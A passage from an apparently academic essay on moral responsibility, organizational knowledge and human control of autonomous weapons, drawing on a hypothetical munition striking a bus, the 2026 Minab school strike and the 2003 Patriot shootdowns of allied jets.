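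As far as anyone has reported, the target description in Zaporizhzhia was of an object. A person can intend to blow up a propane tank without intending the death of the customer beside it, even if that death is nearly certain. Bratman's test for such cases compares a bomber who attacks a school to demoralize the enemy with one who attacks an arms factory next to a school. Both expect the same children to die. But the first wants the children dead and so will avoid doing anything that might cause the enemy to evacuate the school, while the second has no reason to care whether it is evacuated. If the Russian operators timed the strike for when the station would be full, that would be evidence that they intended to kill people. The code on the module lists what the drone would attack, so it cannot settle what anyone hoped to achieve.

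The test gives an odd result for the bus. If the bus had turned off the road after the munition selected it, the munition would have turned too, provided it could follow moving vehicles. If a person adjusted an attack in this way, it would be strong evidence that they intended to destroy that vehicle. But no human had any plan about the bus, and only a machine was pursuing it.

### Mistaken targets and side effects

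Killing someone mistaken for a legitimate target differs from killing someone who is standing near one. Suppose the munition had hit a real military truck and the blast had killed a family walking past. The army would still have achieved its aim if the family had stayed at home, so their deaths would be a side effect. The passengers on the bus died because the munition aimed at their vehicle, and their deaths did not help the army destroy a truck.

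An attacker can therefore weigh a side effect in advance, but not a mistake. A commander who sees the family can ask whether attacking the truck is worth their lives. If the target is actually a bus, knowing that would remove the reason to attack, so the commander would have nothing to weigh.

An army can weigh a weapon's error rate in advance. Suppose it launches a hundred munitions, each hits a vehicle, and every vehicle hit by mistake has five civilians in it. At the army's limit of two errors in a hundred, it should expect to destroy 98 trucks and kill ten civilians. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* warns that cheap autonomous weapons can be militarily worthwhile even if the software is wrong a quarter of the time, because an army can send so many. At that rate, the same hundred launches would destroy 75 trucks and kill 125 civilians.

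Each of those deaths would still be a mistake that nobody intended. But the people who approved the weapon would have expected about that many deaths and accepted them in order to destroy the trucks, which is also how commanders treat side effects. It seems right to judge those people by whether destroying the trucks justified the deaths, and too lenient to excuse them because each attack was aimed at a truck. The distinction also matters legally, since war crimes generally require intent.

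The deaths in Zaporizhzhia fit neither description neatly. The drone did not misidentify the three people as a target, and it did not kill them by hitting its target. If it had reached the tanks, the same people might have died, either as a side effect of the attack or as its purpose.

### Joint responsibility without a group mind

Miller thinks collective responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does is simply joint responsibility, and that it can arise from what people together failed to do as well as what they did.

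His example is a strike by a remotely piloted drone. A soldier sees a man digging and reports that the man is laying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts correctly conclude that the soldier was right, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. The soldier, analysts, commander and operator killed the man together and are jointly responsible for his death, in addition to any individual responsibility they have for their own jobs.

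In earlier work, Miller builds larger joint actions out of smaller ones, which allows an account of a drone crew to extend to an army. A mortar squad destroys the enemy's guns, aircraft provide cover, and infantry take the ground. Each group acts jointly, and together the groups win the battle. Institutional roles connect people who never meet. An army can write a duty into a role in advance, for instance by requiring testers to include any vehicle type the manual warns about in their tests. Such a rule may spell out an existing duty or create a new one. If a tester ignores the rule, the army knows whom to discipline.

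Miller also considers weapons that learn and so become less predictable. He argues that if politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects were unpredictable and deployed it anyway, they are morally responsible for unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller concludes that there is no moral responsibility gap, although there may be a legal one. He still assumes that lethal weapons with no human in or on the loop are unacceptable, but for reasons of control rather than because no one would be to blame.

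One objection is that this makes everyone a little guilty. Hannah Arendt warned that where all are guilty, nobody is, and an army might welcome the chance to spread the blame for an attack on a bus across two hundred people. Miller's condition about information partly answers this objection. The labeller does not share the blame, because he or she did not know there was a weapon and had no reason to suspect it. The designer, the lawyer, the procurement official and the commander still do, because they all knew something about the risk.

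Joint responsibility also need not be divided into small shares, as the case of the ten people who push a man off a cliff shows. But those ten intended his death, while the people behind the munition intended to destroy trucks and accepted a risk to others. They are jointly responsible for accepting that risk. If the risk was unreasonable, Miller's view allows us to blame each of those who knew enough to see that. If it was reasonable, they may jointly owe the families an explanation and some help, but it is hard to see why any of them deserves blame. So Miller can deny that there is a gap in the bus case only if knowingly taking even a reasonable risk is enough for blame, or if responsibility need not involve blame.

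Defenders of group agency would point to the targeting cell, which can approve a strike that all three of its members reject. Miller could reply that the members jointly adopted the procedure and are responsible for what it produces. That is convincing for three people who could change the procedure the same day, but less so for an army whose procedures are older than anyone serving in it. By the time the munition hits the bus, the official who bought it may have retired and the general who proposed the error limit may be dead. Their joint responsibility does not pass to their successors, but on the group-agent view the army itself made those decisions and can still be held responsible for them.

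Miller's view is more useful to an investigator, who has to look for particular people and ask what each was supposed to do. Blaming the army can give the investigator a reason to stop looking. The two views are compatible in most cases, since List thinks that individuals can share responsibility with the group agents they serve. They conflict mainly when every member did what their role required, or when nobody had enough information to be at fault. The designer knew that modified vehicles could confuse the munition, and mechanics in the region knew that they were turning army trucks into buses, but none of the seven knew both.

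## What an organization knows when it attacks

An officer who can call off an attack at any moment still has little control over it without knowing what the weapon is about to hit. Blame also depends on knowledge, and none of the seven people in the bus case knew everything that mattered. If we are to attribute control and blame to the army instead, we have to say what it takes for an army to know something, and whether it can know something that none of its members knows.

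### How a ship's crew finds its position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he called the *Palau*, and described its work in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). In open water one sailor could do the whole job. Near a harbor, the ship needed a new position every few minutes, and no one could work that fast alone. The team therefore divided the task:

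1. The plotter, who worked at the chart, chose three landmarks. A recorder passed their names by telephone to two sailors, one on each side of the ship.
2. When the recorder said "mark", the sailors read the direction of each landmark through a telescopic sight with a compass scale.
3. The recorder wrote these bearings in a log and repeated them to the plotter.
4. The plotter drew a line through each landmark along its bearing. The ship had to be somewhere on every line, and so where the lines crossed.
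5. The plotter projected the ship's course forward and chose landmarks for the next round.

The sailors at the sights knew directions but not the ship's position, and the plotter might not see any landmarks. The compass, the log and the chart also held some of the information the team needed. Hutchins concluded that the people and their instruments computed the position together, and that the team had abilities its members lacked.

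The team used a third landmark to catch mistakes. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, even if one bearing is wrong. Three lines usually form a small triangle, and a large triangle shows the plotter that something is wrong. An error of one degree in the bearing of a lighthouse two nautical miles away moves the line by about 65 metres. Many plotters had once taken bearings themselves, so they knew what mistakes to expect. Hutchins thought this overlap in knowledge made the team much more reliable.

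The team could also reorganize itself. When the main compass failed as the ship was entering harbor, the crew had to calculate each bearing from four numbers:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Deviation is the error caused by the ship's magnetism, variation is the difference between magnetic and true north, and the relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the ship's bow. Over several dozen bearings, the recorder and the plotter settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic without anyone having designed it.

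### Three tests of organizational knowledge

Organizational knowledge is what an organization can be said to know, given the information in its members, files and machines and how they are connected. There are at least three ways to test for it.

- *Some member knows.* The organization knows whatever a member has learned in the course of the job. Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to a company in this way.
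- *The pieces add up.* The organization knows a fact if its members' separate pieces of information together amount to knowledge of it, even if nobody has put them together.
- *The information reaches those who decide.* The organization knows a fact only if the people making the relevant decision have it.

The *Palau* passes all three tests because the plotter combines the pieces of information and reports the result to the officers directing the ship. When nobody does the plotter's job, an organization can pass some of the tests and fail others.

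The second test is known in American law as the collective knowledge doctrine, and its leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer in Boston withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second employee another part and a third the rest, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that companies divide up knowledge, so what a company knows about an operation is the sum of those parts. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by making sure that no employee understood very much.

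The crime also had to be willful, however, and for that the court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report, not on the combined states of mind of innocent employees. In 2010, in a case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, another federal appeals court held that a jury could not find that a company had knowingly made false claims merely by combining what different employees knew. The doctrine therefore seems safer for showing which facts an organization knew than for showing that it had a guilty state of mind.

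Even for facts, this test can attribute too much knowledge to an organization. Suppose an army cook had once ridden in a rebuilt bus. The cook's memory and the designer's warning about modified vehicles might together be enough for the army to "know" of the danger on the supply road, although the cook and the designer had no reason ever to speak to each other. The third test can attribute too little, since commanders could keep their army ignorant by arranging not to hear bad news.

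Lawyers deal with that fault by asking what someone should have known. An organization should have known a fact if reasonable efforts, given the stakes and the time available, would have brought it to the people deciding. This is a standard for judging ignorance, not a fourth kind of knowledge. Commanders who avoid bad news fail it, but an army that never asked its cooks about buses usually does not.

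### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Humans approved the strike, and the missile was a Tomahawk, which flies to a target people have chosen, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon.

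According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, teachers telephoned parents to collect their children when they heard that bombs were falling on Tehran. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on the way. Ten minutes after leaving for the supermarket, he heard the explosions. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved the pupils. Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school.

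The Americans were attacking an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school. The school building had been part of that base until between 2013 and 2016, when the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used this old data to set the missile's coordinates.

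### The analyst's note and the ignored warnings

Bloomberg reported, in an article that the Los Angeles Times also ran, that an American intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes the article, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people developing targets did not know this.

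On July 7, CNN reported a second failure. According to Harici's summary of that report, *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), the system automatically warned that the intelligence on some targets was years old and needed checking. Senior officers had to approve each target before it went on the strike list, and they approved these despite the warnings. Cohen reports in a follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that two sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

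The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), also drawing on CNN, writes that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts therefore first updated the records of mobile targets that directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. This priority was sensible, but it does little to excuse hitting an unchecked building on the first day, because a building does not move. If the base was too unimportant to check before the war began, the commanders could probably have waited to strike it until someone had checked it, unless they had a reason to hit it early, such as catching the Guard's forces before they dispersed.

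There were also fewer people to catch the mistake. Harici reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm staff from ten to one. Wes Bryant, a former official in a Pentagon office for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that American forces must not strike. Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

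These accounts rely mostly on anonymous officials, and Central Command declined to comment on the reported warnings.

### The part played by AI

Many people at first suspected AI. The American military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude model. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested about a thousand targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, acknowledged that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", but said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

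In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Just Security reports that investigators were still examining whether AI tools had failed to flag the old classification or had passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence", although officials thought AI was an unlikely cause.

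These accounts can be reconciled. The original error was almost certainly human, because someone classified the building when it was part of the base and nobody corrected the record after that changed. Software may have carried the error into the strike plan, but no one has shown publicly that it did. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite pictures, though it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

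### The death toll and the investigation

By July, Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, had identified 157 of the dead by name, Associated Press reported. They were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars puts the total at between 157 and 168. A note introducing Mohammadi (2026), in *The Children of Minab*, also gives a total of 168, but counts only 110 students among them. Cohen attributes a count of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and Xinhua reports nearly 200. Associated Press gives 168 as the state media's figure for all the dead, so some later accounts may have mistaken it for the number of children. The Airwars count seems the most reliable because it is based on names.

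The military soon knew that it had hit the school. Cohen reports that the first two stages of its damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. A general from outside Central Command then led a formal investigation and submitted a report in April. On May 19, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, Central Command was still reviewing the report, and members of Congress wanted it published (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." As of mid-July 2026, the Pentagon had published no findings and announced no punishment.

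Secrecy also limited what the military could learn. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what the investigators learned from interviews, although this information could have helped commanders still attacking Iran to avoid similar mistakes. No one had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts go back over all the relevant intelligence. One American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

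### What the American military knew

Whether the military knew it was attacking a school depends on which test we use for an organization's knowledge and which fact we ask about. In the table, we assume the anonymous officials are right.

| Fact | Some member knew | The pieces added up | It reached those who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building was a school | Yes, the analyst | Yes | No |
| A building on the strike list was a school | No, as far as anyone has reported | Yes, because the analyst knew about the school and the target developers knew about the list | No |
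| The intelligence on some targets was badly out of date | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers in the first row would be less certain if the analyst had recorded only a new fence and some other changes, without recognizing a school. The analyst may have left the job since 2019, but the note was still on file, and the information an organization holds includes its files.

The second row matters most for the charge that the military knowingly attacked a school. Only the collective knowledge doctrine supports that charge, by combining a note from 2019 with a strike list from 2026, though no one is known to have seen both. That seems too weak a basis for calling the attack deliberate, but it is a much better basis for criticizing how the military stored its information. On the *Palau*, the plotter would have noticed that one line was far from the others. At Minab, the note and the target record contradicted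 each other, but they were in separate systems and nobody compared them.

The third row is the most damaging for the commanders. If CNN's sources are right, they did not know about the school, but they had been told that their information was old, so they had reason to doubt it. In the bus case, by contrast, the commander had no reason to doubt the certified error rate.

Such warnings give commanders a reason to check the records, though a warning shared by thousands of records does not identify the one that hides a school. If 3,000 records were out of date and an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare each with a recent satellite picture, the work would take 750 hours, or just under four days for 25 analysts working eight hours a day. A proper review would take longer, but even a quick look might have been enough at Minab, where a picture from December 2025 shows children playing in the schoolyard.

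Human Rights Watch called for an investigation into whether those responsible should have known about the school, and Amnesty International had no doubt that the American authorities "could, and should, have known". The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Just Security finds it hard to see how anyone met that requirement using information about a fixed site that was years out of date, when ordinary commercial satellite pictures showed the change. On the public evidence, Just Security is right. It is harder to say which person should have known, because a lawyer who checked the target against the agency's classification would have found nothing wrong.

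### When nobody knows what a weapon has learned

At Minab, the analyst had written down the missing fact, and anyone in the town could have confirmed it. Someone could also have predicted the mistake in the bus case, because the guide told labellers to classify vehicles by their frame. Suppose instead that the guide had been perfect, but the munition had learned from its training pictures to treat any vehicle with a roof rack as military. Nobody would have chosen that rule or written it down, and nobody would learn of it until the munition attacked a vehicle with a roof rack.

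The army would then fail all three tests. No member knows the rule, what the members know separately doesn't add up to it, and there is nothing to pass on to the commander. Even if the munition stores the rule in the numbers its training produced, it seems wrong to say the army knows the rule until someone can work out from those numbers what the munition will do. On the *Palau*, by comparison, the plotter could read the positions of the landmarks from the chart.

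The philosopher Kate Devitt, in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), asks what would justify people in using an autonomous weapon despite their uncertainty. Devitt proposes a way to assess these weapons, including in the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons, without arguing for or against them. The proposal combines virtue epistemology with a Bayesian view of belief. Virtue epistemology holds that a true belief is knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's competence, not because of luck. Ernest Sosa's standard illustration is an archer whose arrow is blown off course by one gust of wind and back on course by another, so that it hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. On the Bayesian view, people should hold beliefs with degrees of confidence and revise them as evidence comes in.

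On this approach, the army needs to know whether the weapon's success depends on something that will still hold in the next place it is used. A good record is not enough to show this. If the munition has hit 50 military trucks, all of which had roof racks, its success has been lucky in the same way as the archer's.

In the bus case, the army could learn almost nothing about rebuilt buses from the trials, as a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace shows. If we start with no idea of an error rate and then see k errors in n trials, we estimate the chance of an error next time as (k + 1)/(n + 2). The tester recorded six errors in 400 trials, so the estimate for the kinds of vehicle tested is 7/402, or about 1.7%. No rebuilt buses were tested, so the estimate for those is one half, though we should not take that figure literally. Twenty trials on rebuilt buses without an error would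 have reduced the estimate to 1/22, or about 4.5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2%, the army would have needed about 150 trials in a row without an error.

Testers can run such trials only on the kinds of vehicle they think of. But an army can know which vehicles it has tested the weapon on, even if it does not know what the weapon has learned. The tester has the list of vehicle types, and people who live in or patrol the region know what drives on its roads. If someone compares the list with what they know and tells the commander that the weapon is untested on local vehicles, that fact passes all three tests.

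What the army should have known then depends partly on what it should have tested, and on where it should not have used the weapon without further tests. If no reasonable test would have revealed the mistake, not knowing about that mistake is a fair excuse. But the army still knew that a learned system might make unforeseen mistakes, and it has to justify taking that risk. It could set the munition not to fire when a vehicle looks unlike anything in the trials, but the software that recognizes unfamiliar vehicles would probably be learned too, and would need its own trials.

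## Control as a property of the whole system of people and machines

After an accident, investigators often work backwards from the harm until they reach a person who made a mistake. In the bus case they might not find one, because all seven people did their own jobs to the required standard and the munition did what it had learned to do. Some safety engineers therefore treat the people, rules and machines as one sociotechnical system, whose behaviour depends on how its parts interact, and ask what in that system should have prevented the harm. On this approach, an army can lose control of a weapon even though no single part of the army has failed.

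### Normal accidents and drift

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful people are. These systems are complex, so faults in different places combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. Complex systems need people on the spot to use their own judgment, but tightly coupled ones need firm control from the centre, and it is hard to have both. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, contrasts this theory with a more hopeful one, based on organizations that have excellent safety records with dangerous technology, such as the crews of American aircraft carriers. Supporters of the second theory attribute these records to deference to expertise and a habit of learning from mistakes.

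The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen studied how safe systems become unsafe. People at work are always under pressure to save money and effort, and most shortcuts do no harm. An army that watches a road for three days before each launch may cut this to two days when nothing goes wrong, and later to one. By then it is running a much larger risk that nobody decided to take.

### Leveson's model

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for analysing such systems, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, explains the model and applies it to a real shootdown. It starts from constraints, such as "the munition must not attack civilian vehicles". Enforcing a constraint takes a control loop with four parts:

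- The *controller* is the person, office or machine that has to enforce the constraint.
- A *control action* is what the controller does to enforce it, such as giving an order or setting a limit.
- *Feedback* is the information that comes back about what is happening.
- The *process model* is the controller's picture of the thing it is trying to control.

A driver whose speedometer reads ten miles an hour too low can end up speeding while trying to obey the limit, even with working brakes. The driver is the controller, pressing the brake is a control action, and the speedometer gives feedback. The car is speeding because the driver's process model, here a belief about the car's speed, is wrong. On Leveson's account, accidents most often happen when the process model does not match the process. The commander in the bus case believed that only military traffic used the road. This had been true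 for three days but stopped being true that morning, and no feedback reached the commander in time.

These loops form a hierarchy. A ministry controls a headquarters through budgets and rules, the headquarters controls the commander, and the commander controls the operator. Orders pass down the hierarchy, and reports should come back up. The munition is also a controller, at the lowest level, and its process model is the pattern it learned for trucks.

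Leveson distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind | Example from the bus case |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes an action that safety requires | Nobody told the tester to include rebuilt buses in the trials |
| Someone takes an action that is unsafe | The author of the labelling guide told labellers to classify vehicles by their frame |
| Someone acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator launched before anyone had looked at that morning's traffic |
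| An action stops too soon or continues too long | The munition could attack for forty minutes, although a bus might arrive at any time |

Calling an action "unsafe" describes its effect and does not imply fault. A failure to act can also be unsafe, and is the easiest kind of unsafe action to overlook. When the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on an American jet by mistake in December 2024, a watch officer gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

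### The loss of the Tornado

Patriot is an American air defense system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon.

On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributory factors.

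Several things had to coincide for the battery to fire on the Tornado. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. Coalition aircraft were also meant to reply automatically to a coded radio signal, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), but the Tornado did not, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system,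 and had not covered false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

McCarthy goes through the levels of command and finds a mistaken process model at several of them.

| Controller | Mistaken belief | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | Their IFF was working | A cockpit warning, or a radio check after take-off |
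| Patriot crew | A missile was attacking them | The second IFF code, or the wider air picture |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | Possibly that IFF would identify friendly aircraft even for an isolated battery | Attention to how often IFF had failed in exercises |
| British air wing | A check of one IFF mode before engine start was enough | A check of every mode, repeated in flight |

The missing equipment explains only part of what happened. McCarthy notes that the battalion could have used the radio relay to tell the crew to narrow the criteria, and that the crew could then have entered the new ones by hand. The air and land headquarters had exchanged liaison officers, but the approach procedure the Tornado followed did not account for the Patriot batteries' locations.

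McCarthy also recommends that someone other than the ground crew verify an aircraft's IFF codes. The ground crew would presumably test the system with the codes they had just loaded, so the test would not reveal whether they had loaded the wrong set.

### The loss of the F/A-18

After the first accident, commanders kept Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which gave them a second look before anything could fire. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes this new safeguard in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

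On April 2, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and a second battery soon reported one too. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command center "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report was not independent evidence.

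The officer directing the batteries then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The Washington Post reports that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story, quotes the military's summary, according to which the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". This fits Hawley's version better. But according to the summary, people had also violated the procedure for obtaining that status, so Hawley may go too far in claiming that the crews simply did what they had been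 trained to do.

In Leveson's terms, the officer's process model was wrong about the weapon itself. The same order readied the batteries in one mode and made them fire in the other. The standby rule gave commanders a chance to stop and think, but it also meant that the next step was safe only if someone remembered, within seconds, which mode the batteries were in.

### How often Patriot was wrong

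The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the thirty days of the campaign, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The system looks far more reliable when measured against all coalition flights, of which it shot down about one in 20,000.

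Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise rate, but they show why the training was dangerous. With over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a large share of alarms will be false even if the system rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Crews needed to know how often alarms were false, but the Army had trained them to trust the machine. The Board thought that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

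Patriot engaged all nine of those ballistic missiles, and none caused damage or loss of life. Hawley accepts that a human who has to approve every shot may be too slow against a large missile attack. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the Army should have switched the automation off.

### Warnings before the war

A Patriot engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was nuclear destruction. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where most of the aircraft may be friendly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and after that war the Army came to rely on it while reducing its crews' training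 and experience.

This looks much like Rasmussen's drift, except that people had warned the Army. Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers in 1992, without effect. After the shootdowns, Hawley gave it to the Army's investigators, one of whom said that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley has an interest in telling the story this way, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco 2005) published the paper only after the shootdowns. But the Defense Science Board independently found that another problem had been known for years. The encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

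Some of the mistakes went back to the design. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the Army Research Laboratory's 2004 assessment blamed "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch for errors. *Machine Failing* traces such problems to the way armed forces buy software. Officials settle the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. The Army fielded an early Patriot interface even though, as Hawley recalled, it was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

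This loop was also broken, because what soldiers learned did not reach the designers in time for them to use it. In 2017, Hawley found that it was still only partly repaired. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question it, but had not made training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

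### Models made for military autonomy

Leveson's model applies to chemical plants as much as to weapons. Several researchers have proposed models specifically for military AI, and they disagree about what human control should involve.

In 2021, Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework for comprehensive human oversight with three levels: the technical (the weapon), the sociotechnical (the people who operate it) and governance, which includes institutions such as parliaments and courts. At each level they consider control before, during and after a weapon's use, and the resulting grid of nine boxes makes gaps in control easy to see. In the bus case, the army had plenty of control before the launch and almost none during the flight. Afterwards a parliament could demand an explanation, which matters to Verdiesen and her co-authors because they understand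 accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, also think of control as something that emerges from many people and machines over time. They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control. Planners have time to think but know less about the eventual situation, while people in the middle of an attack may know more but have no time. Their solution is to make as many decisions as possible in advance and leave room for late corrections.

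Van Diggelen and colleagues add a strict condition that humans must make every moral decision and machines may only carry these decisions out. A guided torpedo meets this condition because someone has already chosen the ship. A vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat probably does not, since it has some freedom to interpret the order. They admit that the boundary is unclear and needs expert judgment. The munition in the bus case seems to fail the condition, because the army specified "military truck" and the software determined what counted as one.

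It may be impossible to separate human from machine decisions neatly. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that agency, the capacity to make choices and act, is distributed between people and machines and arises from their interaction. Some ways of working leave more room for human judgment than others. The crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, but most of what produced that decision lay in the conditions they worked under. They had a minute to decide, the symbol on their screen indicated a missile, and their training had taught them to believe it.

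Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a more radical proposal in *Meaningful Human Command*: to give up the word "control". They think that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who micromanage them. They follow Australian doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads, while control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that purpose.

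This describes how many officers already think, and it keeps a human responsible for the mission. But mission command works because subordinates understand the mission's purpose. A lieutenant sent to destroy military trucks would let a bus full of civilians pass, even if the order didn't cover rebuilt buses. The munition had the order but no understanding of its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues accept that some principles of mission command apply to machines only in certain contexts. They also seem to criticize a narrow version of control, since van Diggelen and colleagues already allow people to exercise it long before an attack and without directing every movement. Whichever term an army uses, its commanders need feedback, and the Patriot crews show what can happen when people rely on trust instead.

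### Whether a system model leaves anyone to blame

A common objection to such models is that they explain accidents without blaming anyone. McCarthy reports that Leveson even holds that "blame is the enemy of safety". This is sensible advice for a safety investigator, because people who fear punishment are less likely to admit what they did. But the bereaved may want to know who was to blame as well as how to prevent the next accident.

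The aftermath of the shootdowns gives the objection some force. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Nobody was disciplined over the F/A-18 either, although Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Lieutenant White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the young operators responsible. It seems right not to blame them, but the Ministry of Defence's summary lists the contributory factors without naming anyone who should answer for them.

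With hindsight, an investigator can find a missing check behind any accident. But if every accident shows that the system was defective, we cannot use the model to tell a careless army from a careful but unlucky one.

Leveson's own procedure suggests a reply, since it has investigators ask, for each constraint, whether anyone had the job of enforcing it and what the decision-makers knew at the time. The answers show who had the power and the duty to repair each control loop. If these people also had good reason to know it was broken, there is a case for blaming them.

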